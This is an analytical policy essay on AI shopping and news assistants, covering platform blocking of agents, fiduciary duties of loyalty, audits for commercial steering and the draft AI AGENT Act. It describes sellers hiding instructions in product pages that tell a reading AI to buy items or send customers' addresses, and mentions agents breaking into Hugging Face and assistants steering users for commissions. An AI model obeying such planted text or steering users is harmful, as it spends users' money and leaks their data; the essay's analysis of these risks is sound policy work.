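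An assistant built into a phone can meet the same resistance from app makers. Also in December 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance released an assistant on a ZTE phone that operated other companies' apps by reading and tapping the screen. API fees can't stop this type of agent. Users soon reported that WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, was logging them out, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating it.

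### Are the platforms' reasons good ones?

Platforms rarely cite lost advertising as their reason for refusing an assistant. Lin and colleagues suggest asking whether a restriction addresses only a security, privacy or reliability risk that the platform can demonstrate, or broadly hampers rival agents while exempting the platform's own.

Amazon's concern about passwords is the easiest to understand. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave the startup broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that users' login details stay on their own computers and never reach its servers. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store login details, while Meta says that Muse can use them without seeing them. An outside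 security auditor could check most of these claims, and a platform could reasonably require an audit before admitting an assistant.

Amazon's evidence in court was thin, though. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert had said he could not fully reproduce the risks other researchers had described. Only one of the risks in his declaration involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

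Hidden instructions are a more serious danger. A dishonest seller could put a line of tiny text in a product description telling any AI that reads it to buy the heater or to send the customer's address somewhere. Lin and colleagues cite one experiment in which such fine print could mislead agents while people failed to notice it, and another in which deceptive pop-up windows made agents complete far fewer tasks. A misled crawler gives bad advice, but a misled assistant in a logged-in browser could also spend the user's money.

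This is a good reason to make assistants ask before paying, but a weaker reason to ban only other companies' assistants, because Amazon's own assistant presumably reads the same product descriptions. Amazon also controls those pages and could remove hidden text from them, which would protect its own customers and everyone else's. If Lin and colleagues are right about where the conflict may lead, a platform might one day plant such text itself.

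Assistants can raise a platform's computing costs by opening more pages than people do. Suppose ten people shop for heaters and each opens 10 pages, 100 in total. If one of them switches to an assistant that opens 300 pages to compare every model, the total rises to 390. The platform pays to serve nearly four times as many pages and sells the same ten heaters. Assistants also load ads that no person looks at. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* mentions Amazon's argument that it has to filter out such views before it charges advertisers. But a platform can deal with the extra load by limiting how many pages an assistant may open, or by charging for pages above the limit.

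Amazon's complaint about quality is the least convincing. It told the court that Comet's assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and objected in its letter that the assistant didn't give customers the chance to add a product to an existing delivery. The judges found this harm rather abstract, and thought it equally unclear how far customers would hold the assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, but avoiding that personalisation is the main reason for a user who wants her own filter to send an assistant.

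Amazon has a stronger case when it asks assistants to identify themselves. An Amazon spokesperson compared them with food delivery apps, saying that these should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Identification would help a shop investigate fraud and separate human views of ads from automated ones. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, while a restaurant that refuses a delivery app doesn't usually run that app's main competitor. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent also shops on other companies' websites.

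The two halves of Amazon's request also conflict. If a platform blocks assistants that identify themselves, their providers have a good reason to disguise them, and the disguise gives the platform a security argument for blocking them. Platforms could break this cycle by publishing their security conditions and admitting every assistant that meets them, though they may not do so unless a law compels them.

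### Other people's posts

Buying a heater involves hardly anyone's private information except the buyer's, but most of what a user sees on social media belongs to other people. Keller gives the example of a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a short list of friends and claims, in the comments on a private post, that Covid vaccines are a hoax. The question is whether a user's filter company should see any of these pictures or comments.

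Fukuyama answered that middleware companies would not see what a user's friends had shared privately. Keller called this a good answer if privacy comes first, since those friends could then decide which companies to trust with their posts. But a filter could do nothing about a private post that made a claim about vaccines, for example, and it would have trouble competing with Facebook, which sees everything. She estimated that a filter on Facebook might miss content from over 80% of users, based on a study in which the average user had 328 friends and only about 54 of them had public statuses, leaving roughly 84% out of view. This figure counts friends, not posts, and Keller warned that good data were hard to find. Twitter was more open, with about 13% of posts private.

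Friends' wishes have been ignored before. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 revealed that an outside app had collected data about millions of Facebook users through their friends. Keller also saw problems with the usual compromises. Asking every friend for consent would mean sending people too many requests from companies they had never heard of. Lawsuits would come too late, after the data had leaked, and the company might be in another country. Facebook could inspect the filter companies itself, but it would then be policing its own competitors.

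Reisman proposed two layers of intermediaries instead of one. A few closely supervised organisations would hold the sensitive data, and many more filter services would use it through them without getting copies. A small company could then offer an unusual way of ranking posts without anyone having to trust it with sensitive data such as a cousin's pictures.

This would suit a filter that only ranks. The filter company could send its rules to the data holder, which would apply them and send the ranked posts to the user's screen. If residents of the woman's district complained about the drains in a private Facebook group she belongs to, a ranking rule could move their posts to the top of her feed without the company that wrote the rule reading them. A summary is harder, because some model has to read the posts to write it. The data holder would have to run that model as well, and would then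 control much of what went into the summary. A layer with only a few members could also become another gatekeeper, and someone would have to pay for its computers and supervision.

An assistant like Comet's could read the group through her browser today, without the delay of setting all this up. But it would send screenshots containing her neighbours' names and complaints to Perplexity's servers, and the neighbours agreed only to let the group's members see their posts. A small model running on her own laptop could summarise the posts without sending them anywhere. Facebook might still object to the software, as it did to the New York University extension, which volunteers had agreed to run in their own browsers.

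## Can a duty of loyalty bind the provider?

Even if an assistant gets past Amazon's barriers, its provider can still take money from a heater company. Lawyers and financial advisers face similar conflicts of interest, which the law often addresses by imposing a duty of loyalty to the client. Someone who owes such a duty is called a fiduciary.

Suppose the woman with the cold flat asks a financial adviser where to put $50,000 of savings. One fund charges 0.2% a year. Another is much the same but charges 1%, an extra $400 a year, and pays advisers a commission. An adviser who owes her loyalty can't hide the commission or recommend the expensive fund to earn it. He also can't use what she has told him about her finances for his own purposes. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing.

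Good intentions can't resolve some conflicts of interest. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* notes that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Clients need protection from such conflicts because, as Balkin (2015) put it, they cannot easily observe or monitor what professionals do. The woman reading a briefing on the housing vote is in the same position.

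### From client files to AI assistants

Fiduciaries traditionally look after money or property, but Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, observed in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) that doctors, lawyers and accountants also look after sensitive information, which they may not use against the client. He proposed that some online services should owe their users the same duty, whatever their terms of service said. He hoped this would also get around a constitutional obstacle in the United States, because lawyers generally have no First Amendment right to reveal what they know about a client, even though a stranger might have one.

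Balkin did not want one rule for every service, and he thought offering a search function should not by itself make a company a fiduciary. Because it would be hard to decide which companies should be fiduciaries, he took up a suggestion by Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that companies could volunteer for the duty in return for tax breaks or legal immunities. *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (Balkin and Zittrain, 2016) brought the idea to a wider audience.

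A rule about data would stop a provider from selling information about the woman's money worries to a lender, but it might not stop the provider from recommending a bad heater. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposed a broader rule, which would also forbid companies to design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. A provider that designed its assistant to put high-commission heaters first would break that rule even if the assistant used no personal data.

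Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, applied the idea of loyalty to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user's interests first. They thought a provider would probably face a conflict if its revenue depended on how the assistant behaves, so they favoured tying revenue to whether people use the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone. They worried that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who could afford them.

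Technical documents call a web browser a "user agent". In his 2021 paper *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*, Robin Berjon, who works on web standards, argued that a browser should owe its user the duties this name implies. The writer Cory Doctorow discusses the paper in *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*, published on Pluralistic. He distinguishes a clumsy agent, which fails its user through a fault, from a faithless one, which fails its user because it is designed to serve someone else.

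Web standards now contain similar language. The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C's) *Privacy Principles* (2025), which Berjon co-edited and the consortium's members endorsed, says a user agent should act only in its user's interest. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note published in October without that endorsement, counts AI systems that summarise websites as user agents. It says that when users can't readily see which sources these systems relied on, the systems should show them. The note is less strict about money than Aguirre and colleagues are, since it allows a user agent to collect payments as long as its loyalty stays with the user. These documents matter because companies that build browsers help to write them, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring them.

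In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) separates what an agent can do from whom it represents. He calls a very capable assistant that represents somebody else a "double agent", a phrase he takes from security expert Bruce Schneier. He also distinguishes thin from thick loyalty. Thin loyalty requires the provider to have no conflicts of interest, so that it passes on news and offers without bias. Thick loyalty requires it to actively promote the user's best interest, for example by warning a user who is shopping for a heater that none will help much until she seals her windows.

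Whitt would make only a duty of care compulsory, so companies would have to take reasonable steps not to harm people. A duty of loyalty would be voluntary, partly because he thinks a compulsory one is politically unrealistic. Schneier doubts that the market will produce trustworthy agents by itself. A voluntary duty would be useful for a provider that has promised not to run ads, because a legally binding commitment is much harder to drop than a slogan. But the companies with the most to gain from steering users are the least likely to accept one.

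### Why not just disclose the conflict?

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a compulsory duty for AI agents, and their August 2026 Stanford brief explains why they think disclosure is too weak. A disclosure helps someone who has the time, attention and skill to weigh it, and who can go elsewhere if she dislikes what she learns. An agent's user usually can't see which options it rejected. She may also have let it act without asking her, so she may never have occasion to read a warning.

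Suppose the assistant adds "we may earn a commission" to its heater advice. The woman now knows that the provider has a conflict of interest, but not whether it changed the answer. It would help her much more to know that another heater costs $30 less a year to run and earns the provider nothing. A provider that always disclosed such alternatives would have little to gain from steering users toward products that earn it a commission.

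Aguirre and colleagues expect required disclosures to end up either in terms of use that nobody reads or in notices so common that everyone dismisses them, as happened with European privacy notices. The book-buying experiment, in which "Sponsored" labels barely changed people's choices, supports their pessimism. Disclosure can still help people other than the buyer. W3C's *Privacy Principles* says that transparency in general rarely does much for individual choices but gives researchers and reporters information they can use. For example, a public list of commission rates would be very useful to a consumer group, even if someone who needs a heater would find it dull.

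### What the Stanford brief would require

One might expect the law of agency to cover AI agents already, since DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains that it always treats agents as fiduciaries. Genasci Smith and colleagues give two reasons why it probably doesn't. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the assistant itself can't owe anybody a duty. (The appeals court in the Perplexity case reasoned in much the same way, to the user's advantage.) And an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, which ChatGPT's users can't do to OpenAI. The brief therefore asks Congress to place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. It lists four obligations:

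1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
2. Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain her consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

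The second obligation helps the woman with the cold flat most, but the word "materially" weakens it. A provider could argue that a $1 loss on a heater isn't material, even if a million customers lose $1 each.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks argues that courts could start imposing a duty of loyalty now, without Congress. He relies on law that lets judges decide from the facts of a relationship whether it is fiduciary. They would ask how a company markets its assistant, how the assistant presents itself and how far people rely on it. Marks would bar kickbacks and prevent companies from using their terms of service to escape the duty. Under his test, a company would owe users more if it sold its assistant as a trusted personal adviser than if the assistant obviously belonged to a shop.

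This route avoids the brief's problem with control, so the two proposals conflict less than they seem to. But it depends on somebody bringing the first case. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see that they are being steered and each usually loses too little to justify suing.

### Would a news briefing count?

The brief would apply the duty only to agents acting with delegated authority, and only within the task the user delegated. Its model is the American pensions law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The brief would start with sectors that already have such duties, such as healthcare and finance.

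Buying a heater falls in neither sector. The first stage of the brief's proposal would apparently also leave out Amazon's shopping agent, the brief's main example of a conflict of interest. If Congress extended the obligations to shopping, they would fit the heater purchase well enough, at least when the assistant places the order. If the woman only asks for advice and buys the heater herself, the provider could say that she delegated nothing.

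The rule against steering is less likely to cover the housing briefing. The brief defines an agent as a system that carries out tasks in several steps, unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits. A service that searches the news every night and sends her a digest might qualify, but an answer to a single question probably wouldn't. Even if the briefing did qualify, the rule covers steering towards a company's own products and its commercial partners. It might apply to a provider that favoured a publisher for a fee, but not to an assistant that left out the drains because of a poor search.

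Free speech concerns complicate extending a duty of loyalty to the selection of news. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) argues that the AI AGENT Act, a Senate proposal with similar duties, avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments by focusing on commerce, but leaves platforms free to favour their own interests in what people read. Newspapers choose and slant stories without owing their readers a fiduciary duty, and few people would want a judge to decide whether a story about drains should be included. A narrower rule seems more defensible. It could forbid secret payments for including or omitting a story, and bar the provider from using a user's reading history for anything other than preparing the briefing, without requiring courts to judge the briefing itself.

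### Users and shareholders

Lina Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School made the most influential case against information fiduciaries in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which they summarised in a blog post, *Symposium*. They argued that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a second duty to users would divide their loyalties because what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen didn't see how users' interests could prevail without an end to targeted advertising, which Balkin had not asked for. As long as only advertisers paid, the company would have little reason to put users first.

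Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that this gets company law wrong. Directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors could not breach that duty for profit, just as they could not have the company dump toxic waste to save money. In Delaware, whose law Khan and Pozen were discussing, directors who intentionally cause the company to violate its legal obligations can be personally liable. Tuch adds that asset managers have long owed duties to clients while having shareholders of their own, apparently without anyone in the industry seeing a contradiction.

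Tuch's legal argument is stronger, but the economic argument still holds. A director who can't lawfully order disloyalty may still be slow to look for it in a profitable product. In the earlier heater example, steering the woman earned the provider $12 and cost her $8. If 14.6% of users notice, and each dollar they lose costs the provider $3 in future business, the provider expects to lose about $3.50 and comes out about $8.50 ahead. If a regulator took back the $12 whenever it caught a case, it would have to catch about 71% of cases to make steering unprofitable. With a penalty of $120, it would have to catch only about 7%. For the duty to deter steering, regulators would therefore have to either catch most cases or impose penalties much larger than the gain.

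Another of Khan and Pozen's objections is weaker against assistants than it was against Facebook. They argued that Facebook gives users access to a network, which doesn't require most of the data it collects, and that unlike a doctor it offers no expert judgement about their individual problems. An assistant does give individual advice and often needs personal details to do so. Marks thinks the original proposal failed because platforms lacked the purpose, delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires, all of which AI companies now cultivate.

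Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary idea would distract lawmakers from the dominance of a few companies. Much the same concern applies to AI assistants, because a perfectly loyal provider would still choose the filters for hundreds of millions of people. A duty of loyalty alone would not give those people the right to take their filter to another provider.

### Which of her wishes should the assistant serve?

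Like a lawyer, an assistant can ask a client what she wants, but it also has a record of what she does. Suppose a user says she cares most about running costs, yet always picks the heater with the lowest purchase price. She asks for both sides of the housing debate, then skips every article by the side she dislikes. A provider could defend almost any answer by citing either what she says or what she does.

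Aguirre and colleagues admit that "best interest" is hard to define in law because a person's interests can conflict. They suggest that an assistant should ideally learn from its user's choices what she values. But Goodman quotes the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who warn that an agent trained on someone's past shopping risks becoming "a machine for freezing the self". An assistant that learned from the woman's past choices might never show her an argument that could change her mind about the vote.

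W3C's *Privacy Principles* offers a different standard, under which a shortcut serves someone better the closer it comes to what she would have decided with unlimited time and ability. With more time, she would presumably calculate the electricity bill, so the running costs should take priority. The standard is harder to apply to news, because nobody knows what she would think of the housing plan after reading all 400 articles.

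The assistant can often just ask. It could tell her that she usually buys the cheapest heater, that this one would cost her more by spring, and that the choice is hers. Doctorow similarly thinks that when a user makes a dangerous request, a loyal agent should explain the risk and then let the user go ahead anyway.

The law also doesn't need a full theory of what is good for her. Aguirre and colleagues separate clear disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the provider a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are unclear. A duty of thin loyalty would cover only the first. Reasonable people can disagree about whether she should value price over running cost, but the provider's commission shouldn't influence the answer.

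### When a mistake looks like a betrayal

Goodman raises a harder problem, which is that an agent has to infer much of what its user wants, and a plausible but mistaken inference may be difficult to tell apart from self-preferencing. If the assistant recommends a partner's heater because it wrongly concluded that the woman likes that brand, she gets the same advice as if the partner had paid for it. W3C's *User Agents* treats a mistake as disloyal only if the user agent wasn't putting its user first. This is a sensible ethical standard, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether an agent has met it.

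One recommendation will rarely show whether an assistant favors a partner's product, but many might. Suppose a tester asks for a heater 100 times, choosing among five, and the assistant fails to pick the clearly best one 20 times. If each mistake were equally likely to fall on any of the other four, the partner's heater would get about five of them. The probability of it getting 15 or more by chance would be about four in a million.

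Even this wouldn't prove that money was the cause, since the partner may just be a famous brand. A rule against the conflict itself avoids much of the difficulty, because if the provider may not take a commission, nobody has to decide whether the commission caused a particular mistake.

### How could anyone check?

**Paired requests** are the most direct test of whether a sponsor's deal changes the assistant's answers. A tester sends the same request with and without the deal in place, keeping everything else the same. Answers vary from run to run, so each version needs many runs. Suppose the assistant recommended heater B in 30 of 100 runs without the deal and 45 of 100 with it. If the deal had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. To be as confident about a rise from 30% to 32%, the tester would need roughly 5,000 runs of each version. These would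 cost only about $200 at the 2 cents a question estimated earlier, so the obstacle is getting access to the provider's system.

The test would not detect any preference for B the model had acquired in training, because both versions would share it. It also works less well for the news briefing, because switching off a licensing deal with a publisher removes the publisher's articles as well as the provider's reason to favour them. A tester could leave the articles in place and remove only the information that the publisher is a partner, but this would not detect any preference the provider had built into its search index.

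**Logs** record what happened in a single case. For the heater, a log could list the models the assistant considered and its instructions, and record whether it had access to the commission rates. An assistant that never saw the rates couldn't have followed them directly, though someone might have used them earlier to arrange the list. For the briefing, a log could show whether the assistant never found the article about the drains or read it and left it out, but it wouldn't reliably show why. Goodman notes that AI systems can't yet give dependable explanations of their own reasoning, and that when several agents work together it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. A detailed log is also another sensitive record of what the woman reads and buys.

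**Published instructions** would let anyone see a rule such as "prefer partner brands" or "lead with licensed publishers". Publishing them costs little, and volunteers would probably be eager to read them. But a provider could publish one version and run another, and even an accurate text wouldn't reveal how the model was trained or that a newspaper blocks the crawler. The flight experiment also showed that a reassuring line in the instructions doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

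**Outside audits** could cover some of these gaps, because an auditor with legal powers can examine the company as well as the assistant. She could read the contract with the heater company, compare income from each brand with how often the assistant recommends it, and check whether managers' bonuses depend on commissions. She could also run the paired requests on the real system. But an audit shows only how the assistant behaved on the days she examined it, and she has a new conflict of interest if the provider pays her.

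For the briefing, she could check for secret payments in the same way, but she has no complete list of facts to compare it with. On a local question, she could make a rough list from the council's planning documents and the residents' objections, then ask for the briefing many times and count how often each fact is missing. If the drains appear in the objections but never in the briefings, she has found an omission. She would still have to connect it to something the provider gained before she could call it disloyal.

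## What could regulators feasibly require?

Outside auditors can read a provider's contracts only if the law lets them demand the documents. In the United States, a law about what people see online also has to comply with the First Amendment. Supporters of middleware, software that lets users choose their own filters, have long presented it as a way to avoid First Amendment problems, because a law giving users that choice doesn't specify what the filters should show.

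### Would a court treat an answer as speech?

The Supreme Court made the obstacle clearer in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law, for instance, forbade them to remove a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back without finally ruling on either law, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority reasoned that a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of opinion. Goodman reads the decision as a strong signal that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about moderation.

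A law requiring Facebook to allow outside filters would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. It wouldn't favour any opinion, and users who picked a filter would know that Facebook hadn't written the filter's rules. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a somewhat similar law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Facebook could still argue that outsiders were tampering with a feed it had edited, and its argument would be stronger if a filter replaced the feed than if the filter only added labels.

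*Moody* leaves open how the law should treat an assistant's answers. The majority declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the platform's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the judgement to an AI system. Providers could reply that they do have standards, such as the long list OpenAI has published in its Model Spec. They could also point out that an assistant writes whole answers, while Facebook mostly arranges other people's posts. A provider that sold its assistant as a neutral tool for carrying out the user's wishes would have a weaker argument.

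If a court gave answers the same protection as feeds, Congress couldn't require a briefing on the housing vote to mention the drains. It probably couldn't require a reason for omitting each of the 397 other articles, either. The Florida and Texas laws required platforms to explain individual decisions, and the Court said such rules are invalid if they unduly burden expression.

Congress has much more freedom to regulate sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already act against deceptive advertising. In 2013 its staff warned search engines that failing to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones could be deceptive. An assistant that included a paid listing for a heater in its answer without saying so would be doing much the same thing, so the FTC could probably require disclosure without a new law.

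### A right to send an agent

The AI AGENT Act goes well beyond disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. That day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

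The details below follow the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from Senator Mark Warner's office. The law firm's analysis of the bill as introduced describes the same main provisions.

Under the draft, anyone who uses a large platform could appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software that the user expressly authorises to deal with the platform for her, within documented limits, and that she can dismiss. It could manage her purchases, posts, account settings and other online interactions "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Amazon, for example, would have to let a user's assistant look for a heater on its site, and it would break the law if it changed its terms of use to keep such assistants out unreasonably.

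The agent would get no more access than its user has. It would see the platform "as rendered", which suggests that on Facebook it would start from the feed Facebook had already ranked. It could search the site and open pages, but it would have no right to the raw data that a heavy version of middleware needs.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill gives agents a separate way to access the platform and does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The legality of an assistant like Comet would therefore still depend on the hacking and contract law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity, unless the assistant switched to the new access method.

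### Fees and refusals

A platform could set reasonable limits on how often an agent makes requests and charge for requests above those limits. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Any fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent's provider could ask the FTC to review the fee.

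Suppose Amazon allowed 50 free pages per visit, and each further page cost Amazon a tenth of a cent to serve. An assistant that opened 300 pages to compare heaters would owe 25 cents. Lost advertising isn't among the costs the draft lists, so Amazon presumably couldn't also charge for the sponsored heaters that no one saw. Amazon would then have one less way to make independent assistants too expensive to run.

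A platform would need a reason to refuse an agent. It could turn away an agent whose provider hadn't registered with the FTC, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed its privacy and security standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC, which would publish them. After refusing an agent on these grounds, the platform would have to send the FTC a report and give the provider time to fix the problem. The draft suggests 14 days but puts the number in brackets to show that it isn't settled.

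This is close to the arrangement that would stop platforms and assistants from hiding from each other. But on appeal, the FTC could overturn a refusal only if it found the refusal arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision. An assistant company that lost access to Amazon for the three months before Christmas might go out of business even if it won its appeal.

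### Duties nobody can sign away

In return for access, the agent would owe its user something like a duty of loyalty. It could not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause her foreseeable harm, or depart from her instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to record its actions as it took them and show her the record on request. No contract, terms of service or consent from the user could waive these duties.

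In the earlier heater example, recommending the heater that earned the provider $12 and cost the woman $8 would break this rule. So would recommending one that cost her $1, because the draft has no equivalent of "materially" in the Stanford brief. The FTC would also have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If a million customers lost $1 each, the provider would have committed a million violations, and even a modest fine for each would add up to far more than it had earned.

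The phrase about benefiting the agent may not cover commissions. Warner took it from an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025), which defines the agent as a company or other entity. In the new draft, the agent is software and the company that offers it is a separate "provider", so a commission benefits the provider rather than the agent. A court would probably treat the two as one for this purpose, and the rule about reasonable expectations might cover the commission anyway, but a company's lawyers would certainly raise the point.

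The rules on advertising also need work. The draft forbids using a customer's data for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. The guide nevertheless allows contextual advertising, which doesn't rely on tracking people, and possibly links that earn a commission, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests first. Contextual ads are hard to reconcile with the draft's ban. An ad matched to a user's question about heaters uses information she provided, and the FTC would have to decide whether that counts as using her data for advertising.

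Nobody can waive the duties, so a user couldn't trade her shopping data for a free agent even if she wanted to. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Some people who depend on free assistants might then have no agent to appoint.

### Who certifies the agent?

Providers would have to register before their agents could use the new access point, and the FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. The guide explains that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps like the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate those providers.

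A certified provider would be presumed to have met its duties unless the FTC showed otherwise. The draft therefore bars certifiers that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that get most of their revenue from one. But a certifier funded equally by five AI companies would get 20% of its revenue from each and could still qualify. It would have little reason to look hard for steering that all five found profitable.

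Registration would also affect people who want to avoid companies altogether, because the draft counts someone who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. If the woman used the small model on her laptop to read her Facebook feed through the new entrance, she would have to register with the FTC, and the model would owe her duties that she couldn't waive. The FTC could make the form very short, but it would still be strange to require someone to register to filter her own feed.

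If Amazon connected its shop to its own custodial agent, it would, like any platform that offers its own agent, have to give competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. Goodman also expects the loyalty duties to apply to Amazon's assistant, which would then have to act in the customer's interests and not Amazon's. That seems to be the aim, since the draft has a paragraph on agents provided by platforms. But Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill is written on the assumption that people will get their agents from third parties. Amazon could argue that Alexa for Shopping is a feature of its shop, which no customer has "expressly authorised" to represent her. If that argument succeeded, the duties would not cover the assistant with the clearest conflict of interest. Congress could prevent this by defining an agent by what it does for the user rather than by how she appointed it.

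### When the assistant is itself a platform

The draft's definition of an online provider includes companies that offer AI services. A company with a large enough assistant would therefore have to admit other companies' agents, just as Amazon would.

It is unclear which assistants meet the size threshold. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users very probably include more than 50 million Americans, but the threshold counts "customers or subscribers", and someone on the free plan may be neither. The draft uses "end user" for the people who can appoint an agent, so a court could infer that "customer" means something narrower. The ACCESS Act avoids this problem by counting monthly active users.

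If ChatGPT did qualify, an independent assistant could use the woman's account to ask it her question about the housing vote, do the same with any other assistant above the threshold, and compare the answers. She would no longer have to do this by hand. The independent assistant could also leave out the ads below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI would lose very little from this at today's level of ad revenue, but much more if it reached its 2030 goal.

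The independent assistant might also save on searches, its largest expense, because ChatGPT searches the web for free within its usage limits, though OpenAI could charge for heavy use. But if the small company relied on ChatGPT's searches, it would inherit OpenAI's choice of sources, and its assistant couldn't show users a story that was absent from every search it consulted.

The new agent could also make it easier to leave ChatGPT by opening the memory settings and copying the summary there to a rival. But an agent sees only what the user can see, and the draft includes no separate duty to hand over a user's data, so anything the summary omits would stay with OpenAI. The agent couldn't see OpenAI's hidden instructions or ranking either. An access rule would make assistants easier to compare and to leave, but it would not let anyone inspect their filters.

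### Does the bill reach the news?

The draft's wording extends beyond commerce, which Goodman describes as its only focus. The right to appoint an agent covers "online interactions" and posts as well as purchases, and the draft calls for technical standards for messaging and social media. The guide lists managing social media accounts as a use, and *A Framework for America's AI Future*, published by Senator Mark Warner's office in July 2026, includes social media alongside shopping, personal finance and travel.

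An agent that sorted the woman's Facebook feed would therefore probably fall under the bill, and it could not take a secret payment to hide her neighbours' posts about the drains if hiding them harmed her. Goodman mentions selecting content as something an agent might do. She is right that the bill wouldn't stop Facebook from ranking those posts last before the agent sorted the feed, because its duties apply to agents, not feeds.

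Under this bill, a custodial agent is one that deals with a large platform on the user's behalf. An assistant that only searches news sites and the council's planning pages for the morning briefing doesn't qualify, since few if any of those sites have 50 million American subscribers. The same assistant could therefore owe the woman loyalty when it reads her Facebook group but not when it summarises the local newspaper.

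The broader reading also raises First Amendment concerns again. Few people would object to the government registering software that places orders, but registering software that chooses which political posts someone reads looks more like licensing a newspaper, which American courts have rarely tolerated. Facebook could show its own feed without registering, while an outsider would need the FTC's approval to filter it. So the part of the bill closest to the original middleware proposal may be the hardest to defend in court.

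### Mistakes, audits and the regulator

Davis Wright Tremaine mainly objects that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" might get a much more expensive room than she expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments fit this case poorly, because she did authorise the agent. The draft bill sets up a working group to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, but the group's task does not mention users.

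Manipulation makes it harder to decide who should bear a loss. If a seller hides an instruction in a product page and the agent obeys it, the customer, the seller, the platform or the provider could end up bearing the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that sellers will start designing their pages to persuade agents, and that regulators may struggle to separate legitimate persuasion from interference. Opening platforms to more agents could also give attackers more ways in. Some senators are interested in liability for more dramatic failures. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on 30 September to promote a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, against the wishes of much of his party and the White House.

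Goodman's first worry is that nobody yet has the technical means to check agents as the draft requires. She doesn't think this is fatal, because a law can push people to develop the means if the government supports the work. For example, the record-keeping duty could easily require a log of actions, which would show that the agent bought heater B. But the log might not show that the agent considered heater A, so Congress or the FTC would have to require that separately.

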